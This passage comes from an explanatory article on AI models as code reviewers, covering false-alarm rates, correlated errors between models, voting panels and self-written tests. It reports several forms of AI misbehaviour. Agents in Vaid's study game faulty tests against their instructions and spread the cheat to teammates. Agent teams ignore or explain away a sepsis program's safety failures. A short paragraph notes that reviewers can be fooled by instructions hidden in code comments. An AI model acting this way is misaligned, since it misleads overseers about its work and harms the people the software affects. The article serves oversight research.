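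A rejection is only false if the program is really correct, so Farrag also checked the labels. One of the three collections, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, stores its tests inside a function. In simplified form, a test looks like this:

`def check(program): assert program(3) == 6`

This line defines the test, but another line has to call `check` to run it, and the code that Jin and Chen released never called it. Their checking step therefore passed every program in that collection that loaded, including all 533 labeled correct and 252 labeled faulty. When Farrag ran the tests, 26 of the 533 failed, and so did every program labeled faulty. The 533 entries also covered only 91 tasks, so one bad label could count against a model several times.

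Farrag then ran each program against the strongest public tests and removed those whose labels proved wrong, but some mistakes remained. For example, one task gives the program a number and asks for the smallest n such that n factorial is a multiple of that number. For 5, the task's own sample answer is 4, but 4 factorial is 24, which isn't a multiple of 5. A model that rejected the "correct" program for this task would have been right, but the scoring would have counted its answer as an error.

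Farrag looked for more such cases by searching for inputs that would break the supposedly correct programs, especially programs a model had rejected. In all, 79 programs that had passed the stronger tests turned out to be faulty. The last systematic search found 39 of these, and in 29 cases a model had already named the fault.

| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, explain and fix |
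|---|---:|---:|
| Jin and Chen's models, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, after the stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after correcting the labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The third row also includes Java programs and uses a stricter way of reading the models' answers, so better labels don't explain the whole drop. The figure in the last row is probably a little too low, because Farrag searched mostly among rejected programs and may have missed faulty ones that the models accepted. That row also leaves out programs that fail only at numeric limits, such as very large integers. Counting those as correct raises the figure to 8.7%.

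Asking for an explanation and a fix still led to more false rejections in every row, so Jin and Chen were right about the direction of the effect. But the explanation can show a developer what is wrong with a program. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, rejected a faulty greatest-common-divisor function and showed that, given 35 and 21, the function would keep calling itself with the same numbers. When the models correctly rejected a program, 93% of their fixes passed its tests. However, 29% of their fixes to programs that still counted as correct after Farrag's checks broke the program or didn't run. An engineer who lets an agent apply every suggested fix will sometimes damage working code.

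Using a bigger model helped more than letting the model run code. By the labels in the third row, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, while the smaller Haiku rejected 18.6%. A coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra caught all 157 faulty programs from one collection but rejected 18% of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewrite of the program, which can show that the rewrite works but not that the original was broken.

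### Why alarms are worth less when faults are rare

Suppose a model that explains and fixes code reviews 100 short programs, 10 of them faulty. By Farrag's corrected figures, it misses 0.8% of faulty programs and rejects 5.9% of correct ones. On average, it would reject 9.9 of the 10 faulty programs and 5.3 of the 90 correct ones. About a third of its 15.2 rejections would therefore be wrong, even though it would judge about 95% of the programs correctly.

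With p for the share of submissions that are faulty, m for the missed-defect rate and f for the false-rejection rate:

share of alarms that are false = (1 − p) × f / [(1 − p) × f + p × (1 − m)]

The model's own error rates are m and f, but p depends on whoever writes the code. Farrag works out the result for 30 and 10 faulty programs, and the same formula gives the result for one:

| Faulty programs per 100 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
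|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 85% |

As coding agents improve, a model reviewer's alarms become less likely to be right, even if the reviewer stays the same. An engineer who has dismissed five false alarms in a row may not look hard at the sixth. Asking the reviewer only for a verdict would cut the false alarms in the middle row from 5.3 to 3.3, but the engineer would have to find the fault without help.

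### Explaining before deciding

Chip designers also use models as reviewers, because mistakes in a chip are expensive to fix after manufacture. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of circuit modules written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Most of the faulty modules came from models' real failed attempts to write the circuit. Eleven of the 12 reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false rejections ranged from 2% to 59%.

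Here too, two models with similar accuracy made very different errors. GPT-4.1 (70% accurate) missed only 2% of the faulty modules but rejected 59% of the correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B (66% accurate) missed 26% of the faulty modules and rejected 41% of the correct ones.

Mahmud also had to correct some labels. Six modules had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator and worked just like the correct versions. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the apparent missed defects.

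On 42 of the designs, Mahmud also compared real faults with artificial ones, made by changing a single operation in a correct module. Across all the models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Many of the faulty programs that Jin and Chen and Farrag used also had artificial faults, so the missed-defect rates in those studies may be too low.

Asking for reasons reduced false rejections in Mahmud's experiment, which seems to contradict Jin and Chen. The results probably differ because Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. A model can't go back and change what it has already written, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't correct it. One model called a module correct and then concluded in its explanation that the module did the opposite of what the specification required.

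When Mahmud changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, three of the weaker models became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate, mostly because they rejected correct work less often. Asking for the reasoning after the verdict made their answers three times as long but no better.

A reviewer can also be right for the wrong reason. Llama labeled 74% of the faulty modules as faulty, but identified the actual fault in only 41%. Across all 12 models, the reviewers identified the actual fault in 94% of their correct detections. If the explanation is wrong, a developer may check it, find nothing and merge the faulty module.

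### Filtering warnings at Tencent

The Tencent warnings came from a static analyzer, a program that looks for possible bugs without running the code. Such analyzers report anything that might be wrong, so most of their warnings are false. A Tencent developer spends about 10 minutes on each warning, and a second person checks every one the developer dismisses.

Du and colleagues tested whether models could dismiss the false alarms. With a simple prompt, four models removed 26–52% of them, but also 16–38% of the real bugs. The best method, which combined a model with further static analysis, removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept 75–88% of the real bugs. For a warning about division by zero, the analysis finds the conditions needed for the program to reach the division with a zero divisor, and the model judges whether they could all hold at once.

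With Claude Opus 4, the combined method would leave about 20 of the 328 false alarms and 92 of the 105 real bugs. Developers would examine 112 warnings instead of 433, and about four in five would be real instead of one in four. The model's explanations also cut the time per warning from about 10 minutes to about three. But the method would dismiss 13 real bugs, which would go unnoticed unless someone checked the dismissed warnings. Because the company expects a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs and this one would keep about 88%, Du and colleagues suggest that a model replace one of the two rounds of human checking.

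The models did best on division by zero, where the pattern is simple, and worst on code that uses a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) without checking that it points to anything. The cases that every method got wrong were usually in long functions with many conditions. Newer models may do better, but a filter can't find bugs that the analyzer didn't report, and this one handled only three kinds of bug.

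### Large changes and whole programs

Models miss far more of the faults in real code changes than in short programs and circuit modules. The short programs and modules come with complete requirements and fit on a few screens, whereas real changes often depend on code elsewhere.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests agents on 1,800 real pull requests, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. On the open-source pull requests, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. The best figure in February 2026 was 47.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6.

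Human reviewers had caught half of these open-source bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs they had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. This is good evidence for using an agent alongside a colleague, since each found bugs the other missed. It can't show which of them is better alone, because the researchers chose how many bugs of each kind to include. The experiment also doesn't measure how often the agent would reject a sound change, because every pull request contained a bug.

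Security flaws are a harder test. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 265 merged changes that had introduced flaws into programs such as the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Eight frontier models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on the right file but described a different problem. A test that gave credit for commenting on the right file would have counted these as successes.

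Sashiko is an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In a test that used the latest 1,000 fixes, it found 53.6% of the bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. Its developers estimate a false alarm rate below 20%, based on limited manual checks. In *Stop false review statements*, a message to other kernel developers, Kozlowski (2026) estimates 80–90%. Another developer in the same discussion trusts the tool's reviews significantly more than human ones.

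Estimates of how often a model is right may differ partly because they count different things. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), the kernel maintainer Andrew Morton puts Sashiko's hit rate at about 60%, but another maintainer objects that this counts whole reviews rather than comments. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with five comments each, and six of the reviews each find one real bug. Its hit rate by review is 60%, but 44 of its 50 comments (88%) are false alarms.

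Estimates also depend on what is counted. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers mark under 1% of findings from the company's review tool as incorrect, but an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers' suggestions. However, developers may reject a sound suggestion because it isn't worth the trouble. A company would need to have someone check a sample of comments on its own code before relying on any of these percentages.

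Models do even worse when they search a whole program instead of reviewing one change. In *PROBE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 searched five open-source projects and found 21.2% of 755 bugs that the maintainers had fixed. Only 10% of its 1,707 findings matched one of those bugs. Some of the rest may be real bugs that nobody has fixed, so the false-alarm rate could be well below 90%.

### What the change doesn't contain

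Models are best at finding faults that show in the code itself, such as a wrong operator, a missing check or a result that contradicts the written requirement. They do worse when finding a fault takes background knowledge. In the study with 1,800 pull requests, the agents' results fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, partly because more of those bugs depended on knowledge of the project. The agents also had more trouble with large, mixed changes, and sometimes relied on a misleading description or comment. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a flaw in Firefox that a reviewer could catch only by knowing how Windows controls access to resources and which parts of the browser should trust each other.

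Frontier models also did badly in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tested whether they can tell wrong work from correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. Claude Fable 5 accepted 93% and rejected 1%. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong work and 58% of the correct work, so it was much stricter but even worse at telling them apart. The low missed-defect rates on short programs don't carry over to every kind of review.

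Sometimes a model reviewer raises a concern and approves the work anyway. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), models reviewed patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific problem with the code's behavior but still passed the patch, while in 106 it raised no concern. An engineer who reads only the verdict would miss the problems named in those 163 reviews.

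Some projects also review the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on the project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), an early study of these reviews, finds that AI reviewers miss problems that people catch. An instruction can go out of date without containing a visible mistake, so a reviewer may have to know the project to notice. Catching an outdated instruction is therefore a validation problem, like the pump's five seconds.

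A model reviewing the pump code won't find the eight-second start-up delay in the code or the specification. It may know enough about pumps in general to ask what happens at start-up, and an engineer could make that more likely by giving it the pump's manual and records from the site. But in Jin and Chen's experiment, rejecting the code for this reason would have counted as a false rejection, because nobody had stated the requirement. An engineer who tunes a reviewer to avoid false rejections may teach it to stop asking such questions. It would be safer to ask the model separately whether the code meets the specification and what unstated assumptions the specification relies on.

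## Does a second model catch what the first one missed?

An engineer who doesn't fully trust one model's review can ask another model to review the work too. This costs little and takes minutes, but it helps only if the second model notices things the first one missed. Two models may be more likely than two people to miss the same things, because developers train them on much of the same text and code.

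### Four kinds of second opinion

A model reviewer can be nearly identical to the agent that wrote the code or fairly different from it:

| Reviewer | What changes | What probably stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | The instruction, and some chance variation in the answer | The builder's reasoning, its reading of the request and its training |
| The same model in a new conversation | The reviewer no longer sees the builder's reasoning | The training, and any blind spots that come from it |
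| Another model from the same developer | Some habits that depend on a model's size or generation | Much of the training data and many of the training methods |
| A model from another developer | The developer's own methods, and usually the model's ancestry | Public code and text |

In the pump example, the agent took "zero for five seconds" to mean five seconds added up over the day. If the engineer asks for a review in the same conversation, that conversation still contains the agent's interpretation and the code and tests based on it. In a new conversation, the same model may correctly read the requirement as five seconds in a row. But if its training makes it likely to misread such phrases, it may misread this one again. Bun's paired reviewers had this weakness because they used the implementer's model. A model from another developer is more likely to read the phrase differently. Any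 of these reviewers would still check the code against a requirement that ignores the eight-second start-up.

Ghanem warns against relying on a reviewer model just because it comes from a different developer. He lists six things that a builder and a reviewer can share: training data, ancestry, training procedure, tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using a reviewer from another company changes the training procedure and may change the ancestry, but not necessarily anything else. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs that nine models wrote. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

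### How alike are models' mistakes?

Errors are correlated when two checkers make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines a closely related pattern, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

In one collection, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In the other collection, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options. There, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

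Models from the same developer matched more often, but by only 2.2 percentage points in the first collection and 6.6 in the second. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 13.5 points more often in the first collection but only about 5 points more often in the second, a smaller effect than that of a shared developer. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two, so someone using one to check the other would have had no warning.

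This measure starts from questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't show how often one model gets a question right when the other gets it wrong, which is what matters in a second reviewer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer. It starts from an older formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

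Here, two models agree on a question when both get it right or both get it wrong. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two models with that accuracy agreed 91% of the time, their similarity would be 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. Goel and colleagues refine the formula by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option.

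With this measure, they too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A pair of better models can still make fewer shared mistakes, even if the second model catches a smaller share of the first one's mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Both are wrong on 8.8% of items, so the second catches 56% of the first one's mistakes. If later models are each wrong only 5% of the time but the correlation rises to 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1% of items, and the second catches 38% of the first one's mistakes.

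### Judges that favor similar models

A second model can also be biased toward models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Much of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble each other and deserve high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

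In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

This can happen without favoritism, because a judge with the same misconception as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer no matter who wrote it. But Ghanem cites other researchers who found that models recognize their own writing and score it more favorably than people do. An engineer can reduce that bias by hiding which model wrote the code or by using another model as the judge, but neither step removes a shared misconception.

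Kim and colleagues ran a simpler test of judges, using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated models that were more accurate. If an engineer saves money by having a small model review a large model's code, the small model may therefore flag correct code as wrong where it would have made a mistake itself.

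### Two models that accept the same false claim

If two reviewers approve a change, the engineer can't tell whether both are right or both have missed the same fault. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied this problem in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave the models true and false claims from five public datasets and defined false agreement as the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

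False agreement depends on how often each model accepts a false claim (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation between their errors (ρ):

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the errors were unrelated, we would expect the product p₁p₂, and the rest comes from correlation. This is the same idea as the earlier formula for two reviewers, but applied to errors that researchers can count.

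Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

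Pairing the two models whose errors are least correlated can let through more false claims than pairing more similar models. On one dataset of short factual statements, 4.9% of the false claims got past both models in the least correlated pair, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. The less similar models were less accurate, which outweighed the benefit of their differences.

To measure whether two models make the same errors, someone normally has to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that partly avoids this problem by using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, a tester knows they share an error without looking up which claim is false.

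An engineer could try this on the pump code by asking two reviewers, in separate sessions, whether the counter resets when water flows again and whether it keeps its total. The test can't catch an error if both reviewers consistently give the wrong answer, because their answers look the same as if both were right. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The test could prove an error in only 2–11% of them.

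The models in this study judged fixed claims, not one another's work. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors are more correlated when one model reviews another's writing, but they haven't tested this.

### Working out one pair

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the figures needed to apply the formula to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Claude was wrong on 31.7% of 1,000 items and Gemini on 32.4%, and the correlation between their errors was 0.603.

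- If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.317 × 0.324 = 10.3% of items.
- The correlation adds 0.603 × √(0.317 × 0.683) × √(0.324 × 0.676) = 13.1%.
- Both are therefore wrong on about 23.4% of items.

In this test, Claude was right on only about 28% of the items that Gemini got wrong, compared with 68% if their errors had been unrelated. Their errors were the most correlated of any pair of the nine. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was slightly less accurate than Claude, but its errors had a correlation of only 0.161 with Gemini's. It was right on about 56% of the items that Gemini got wrong, about twice Claude's share, so it would have been a more useful second opinion for someone already using Gemini.

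Many of the items were ambiguous, and models that shared a reasonable minority view counted as wrong together. But Kohli also tested the models on 1,000 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, where the right choice was fixed in advance, and the average correlation was slightly higher (0.44, compared with 0.39). The models date from 2025 and weren't reviewing code, so an engineer can't use the figures to decide which pair to buy today.

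### Would a panel of models do better?

Monperrus argues that agents should replace human inspection, and recommends a panel to protect against missed faults. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, Monperrus writes, and people can't keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. As model reviewers improve, there are fewer faults that only a person would catch, while a person's time costs as much as before. Monperrus concludes that human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth.

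Monperrus reports no new experiment, and the paper's clearest evidence of progress concerns fixing software, not reviewing it. On a well-known set of real programming problems, the share that the best agents solved rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. The claim that people no longer add much is also hard to reconcile with the test on 1,800 pull requests, in which even the best agent missed about a fifth of the open-source bugs that human reviewers had caught.

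Monperrus proposes a panel of agents that must all approve a change, preferably using different models and prompts. Monperrus also wants reviewers that report low confidence, and specialized models to look for security flaws.

Kohli's results suggest that adding more models brings little benefit. For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

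effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been unrelated. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model clearly beat the panel, though an engineer without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best.

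Kohli also estimates that ten people's answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison with the models favors people because their own majority determined which answers counted as right. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

However, Monperrus wants the reviewers to be unanimous, which is stricter than a majority vote. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%, whereas a single model was wrong about a third of the time. But the judges disagreed on the other 681 items, so a person would have to step in on those under Monperrus's plan. Reviewers would probably agree more often on ordinary code changes, but an engineer who adopts the rule would need to count how many changes it sends back to a person to know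 whether it saves work.

Requiring unanimous approval also lets any one reviewer block a correct change. At the 5.9% false-rejection rate that Farrag measured on short programs, three reviewers with independent errors would reject about 17% of correct changes. If their errors were correlated, they would reject fewer correct changes because their false rejections would overlap, but they might also all miss the same faults.

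Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no voting method can produce a right answer if every model in the group gets the question wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, every model in the group failed on 7.9%. On open-ended mathematics questions, all of them failed on 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted by a statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors. Combining models rarely beat the best single one unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on which question.

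Some experiments with code are more encouraging. Ghanem describes the two recent studies that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. In one, agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the original anti-missile program. Groups of three versions voting by majority had about 131 failures on average, compared with about 387 for single versions. In the other, 12 models solved 224 problems, and combining five programs by majority vote produced less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The result depended much more on which models the researchers combined than on the programming language or the prompt. A panel can therefore be worth having, but rewording the prompt to one model is a poor substitute for combining several well-chosen models.

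A panel also offers limited protection against sabotage. Someone who submits a change can hide instructions to the reviewing model in a code comment, for example to ignore a security flaw. Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defense exists. Ghanem points out that attacks designed for one machine-learning model often work on similar ones, so a trick that fools one member of a panel may fool the others.

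### Measuring independence instead of assuming it

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem proposes that companies measure how independent a reviewer is of a builder. The paper is about security, where models now write software, defend it and attack it to find its flaws. Two companies with separate managers and budgets may still use the same model for these jobs. They would then meet the usual standards of independence but overlook the same flaws.

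The proposal compares how often a reviewer misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the builder's outputs that are flawed and pass review / (builder's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere)

Suppose a builder makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 tasks. The reviewer misses 20% of flaws that somebody else planted, so we would expect it to miss two of the builder's 10. If it misses five, the ratio of actual to expected misses is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer catches this builder's mistakes as often as the planted flaws, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it catches them more often.

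A high ratio doesn't prove that the two models share blind spots, because the builder's flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. In Mahmud's experiment with circuit designs, models missed real faults about three times as often as artificial ones, and most of those models had no particular connection to the model that made the fault. Giving several reviewers the same flaws is more informative. Ghanem's testing plan does this with the builder's own model, models from other developers and ordinary analysis tools. If only the builder's own model has a high ratio, shared blind spots are the likely reason.

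Ghanem recommends a separate figure for each type of flaw, since a reviewer might be good at catching a builder's memory errors but bad at catching its mistakes about who may access what. The company should repeat the test whenever either model changes, and keep the flaws secret so nobody can prepare for them.

Ghanem hasn't carried out the plan, but predicts that the developer's name will be a poor predictor of the result. Gorbett and colleagues' finding that pairs vary much more than families is consistent with this. A lone engineer would struggle to run such a test, because it requires finding nearly all of the builder's flaws first. An employer or a company that sells review tools could run it and publish the results.

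### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Some engineers go further and have agents work as a team, with separate coders, reviewers and a manager. Diffusion of responsibility seems to affect these teams as it does groups of people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model but had its own conversation.

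In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

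A language model then read the transcripts to see what the agents had done. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and less often noticed that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Some agents said another agent should deal with the problem, while others explained it away or ignored it. These differences in behavior statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

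The researchers couldn't assign these behaviors at random, so the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts was also a Claude model, so it may have missed some of the same problems the agents missed.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the teams. They also repeated the experiment with a news recommender, where the agents had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The table shows the average improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

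| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead had to make sure that the whole program was safe, and could change any file to do so. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Each reviewer approved one coder's part, and every part could look fine while the whole program sent sick patients home. Telling all the coders that they were responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

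The score measures how the agents balanced safety and cost, not how many coding faults they missed, and the experiment covered only Claude models. The results still give an engineer a good reason to have one agent run the finished program and fix any problems, instead of just adding reviewers. On the recommender, the gap was smaller for the most capable model and the same behaviors explained little of the difference, so a safety lead may not always be enough.

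Agents in a team can also pick up bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, which agents could report instead. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule, compared with 33% of agents in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen any teammate's work.

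Most of that difference seems to have come from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Vaid also found that cheating spreads from one agent to another. After the first round, every agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labeled code that passed the tests as accepted, so a successful cheat looked like approved work. An engineer running several agents should keep cheats out of the files the agents share and avoid suggesting that passing the tests is all that matters.

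## Can tests and machine-checked proofs replace reviewers?

An engineer who asks a second model whether the pump code is right gets an opinion, and that model may have made the same mistake as the builder. If the engineer instead runs the controller on a test bench with a dry pipe, the pump either stops or keeps going. Compilers, tests and proof checkers also apply fixed rules to the work, so a confident comment in the code doesn't affect the result, and anyone who repeats the check should get the same result.

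Someone still has to decide what the tests and proofs should check and which result counts as right. If the model that wrote the code also makes those decisions, it can repeat its mistakes in the checks.

### A dosing function that passes every test

Suppose a hospital wants software that works out a dose of medicine from a child's weight, at 15 mg per kilogram and never more than 1,000 mg. A model writes the specification and assumes that the weight will arrive in kilograms. It then writes the code, which takes the smaller of two numbers:

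`dose = min(15 * weight, 1000)`

The language model also writes two tests, which check that a weight of 20 gives 300 mg and a weight of 100 gives 1,000 mg. Both pass. But the ward's scale sends the weight in pounds, so a 20 kg child is entered as 44 and gets 660 mg instead of 300 mg.

The usual measures of test quality look excellent here. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is 100%. The tests also do perfectly in mutation testing, in which someone plants small faults in the code and counts how many make a test fail:

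- Changing 15 to 16 makes the first result 320 mg.
- Taking the larger number instead of the smaller makes the first result 1,000 mg.
- Raising the limit to 1,100 makes the second result 1,100 mg.

The tests catch all three planted faults, but the original function more than doubles the dose for any child under 30 kg. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) point out in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* that mutation testing needs tests that pass on the original code. It therefore can't show whether the tests would expose a bug already in that code.

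Planted faults are better at exposing tests that run the code but check almost nothing. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes the tests that models tend to write for their own code as "green and nearly empty of fault-detecting power". *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends planting faults especially when a single agent writes both the code and the tests and then judges the tests. AI can speed up the tedious job of planting faults, though some planted changes don't change what the program does.

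A tester could find the wrong unit by putting a 20 kg weight on the ward's scale and checking the dose. Programmers can also label numbers with their units, so that the compiler rejects pounds where the code needs kilograms. But someone still has to find out which unit the scale uses and label its output correctly.

### When the model has already seen the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much a model's own code affects the tests it writes. Five models wrote short programs, and the researchers kept some of the faulty ones, excluding those with obvious faults. The models' tests caught 25% of the faults when written in a new session that contained only the task description, but about 14% when written in a session that already contained the faulty code.

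Asking the models to reason step by step or to double-check their tests didn't close the gap. Once a model could see the code, adding the task description hardly helped either. Line coverage can't explain the difference, because it was about 97% either way. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the faulty behavior less often than tests written with the code visible, but they still caught more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that tests written with the code visible more often marked a wrong result as correct, though they didn't measure this directly.

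Zhao and colleagues give an example from a widely used Java library. One function compares two pieces of text and should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if the program stores them in different ways. A faulty version treated them as different. When a model was shown the correct version, it wrote a test that required the answer "equal", but when it was shown the faulty version, it wrote one that required "not equal". The second test passes while the bug is there and fails once someone fixes it.

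The same study covered 11 models and more than 100,000 tests. When the code was sound to begin with, models whose tests covered more of it also tended to catch more bugs. But coverage had little connection with whether the tests found a bug that was already in the code. An engineer checking new code from an agent is in this second situation, so high coverage is weak evidence that the code is right.

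Models can still write good tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) concludes that Claude's tests are no weaker than people's. It also cites a comparison in which a model's tests caught 69% of a set of real Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught 17.2%. However, the model had the bug report and the fix, which showed what to test for.

A lone engineer can have a model write the tests from the requirement in a separate session, before any code exists. This takes little effort and should help, but it isn't enough. In an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models that wrote tests without seeing the code still missed three-quarters of the faults they had made themselves. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may do better, but *TestSuiteBench* (2026) also finds that coding agents struggle to write strong tests from specifications. Bun's developers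 avoided much of this problem because they already had tests for the old program.

The engineer should also stop the agent from changing the tests to suit the code. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), an essay on designing chips with AI, treats any change to a test as a change to the specification that needs its own review. Sometimes the test is wrong, but the agent whose code has to pass it shouldn't decide that.

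### Planted faults in chip designs

A fault in a finished chip may be permanent, so chip designers write verification plans, which list the inputs to apply to a circuit and the outputs to check. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an attempt to measure how well models write such plans. The researchers planted four security faults in each of 31 circuit designs, 124 in all. Before using the faults, they confirmed that permitted inputs could expose each one and that no two in the same circuit were equivalent.

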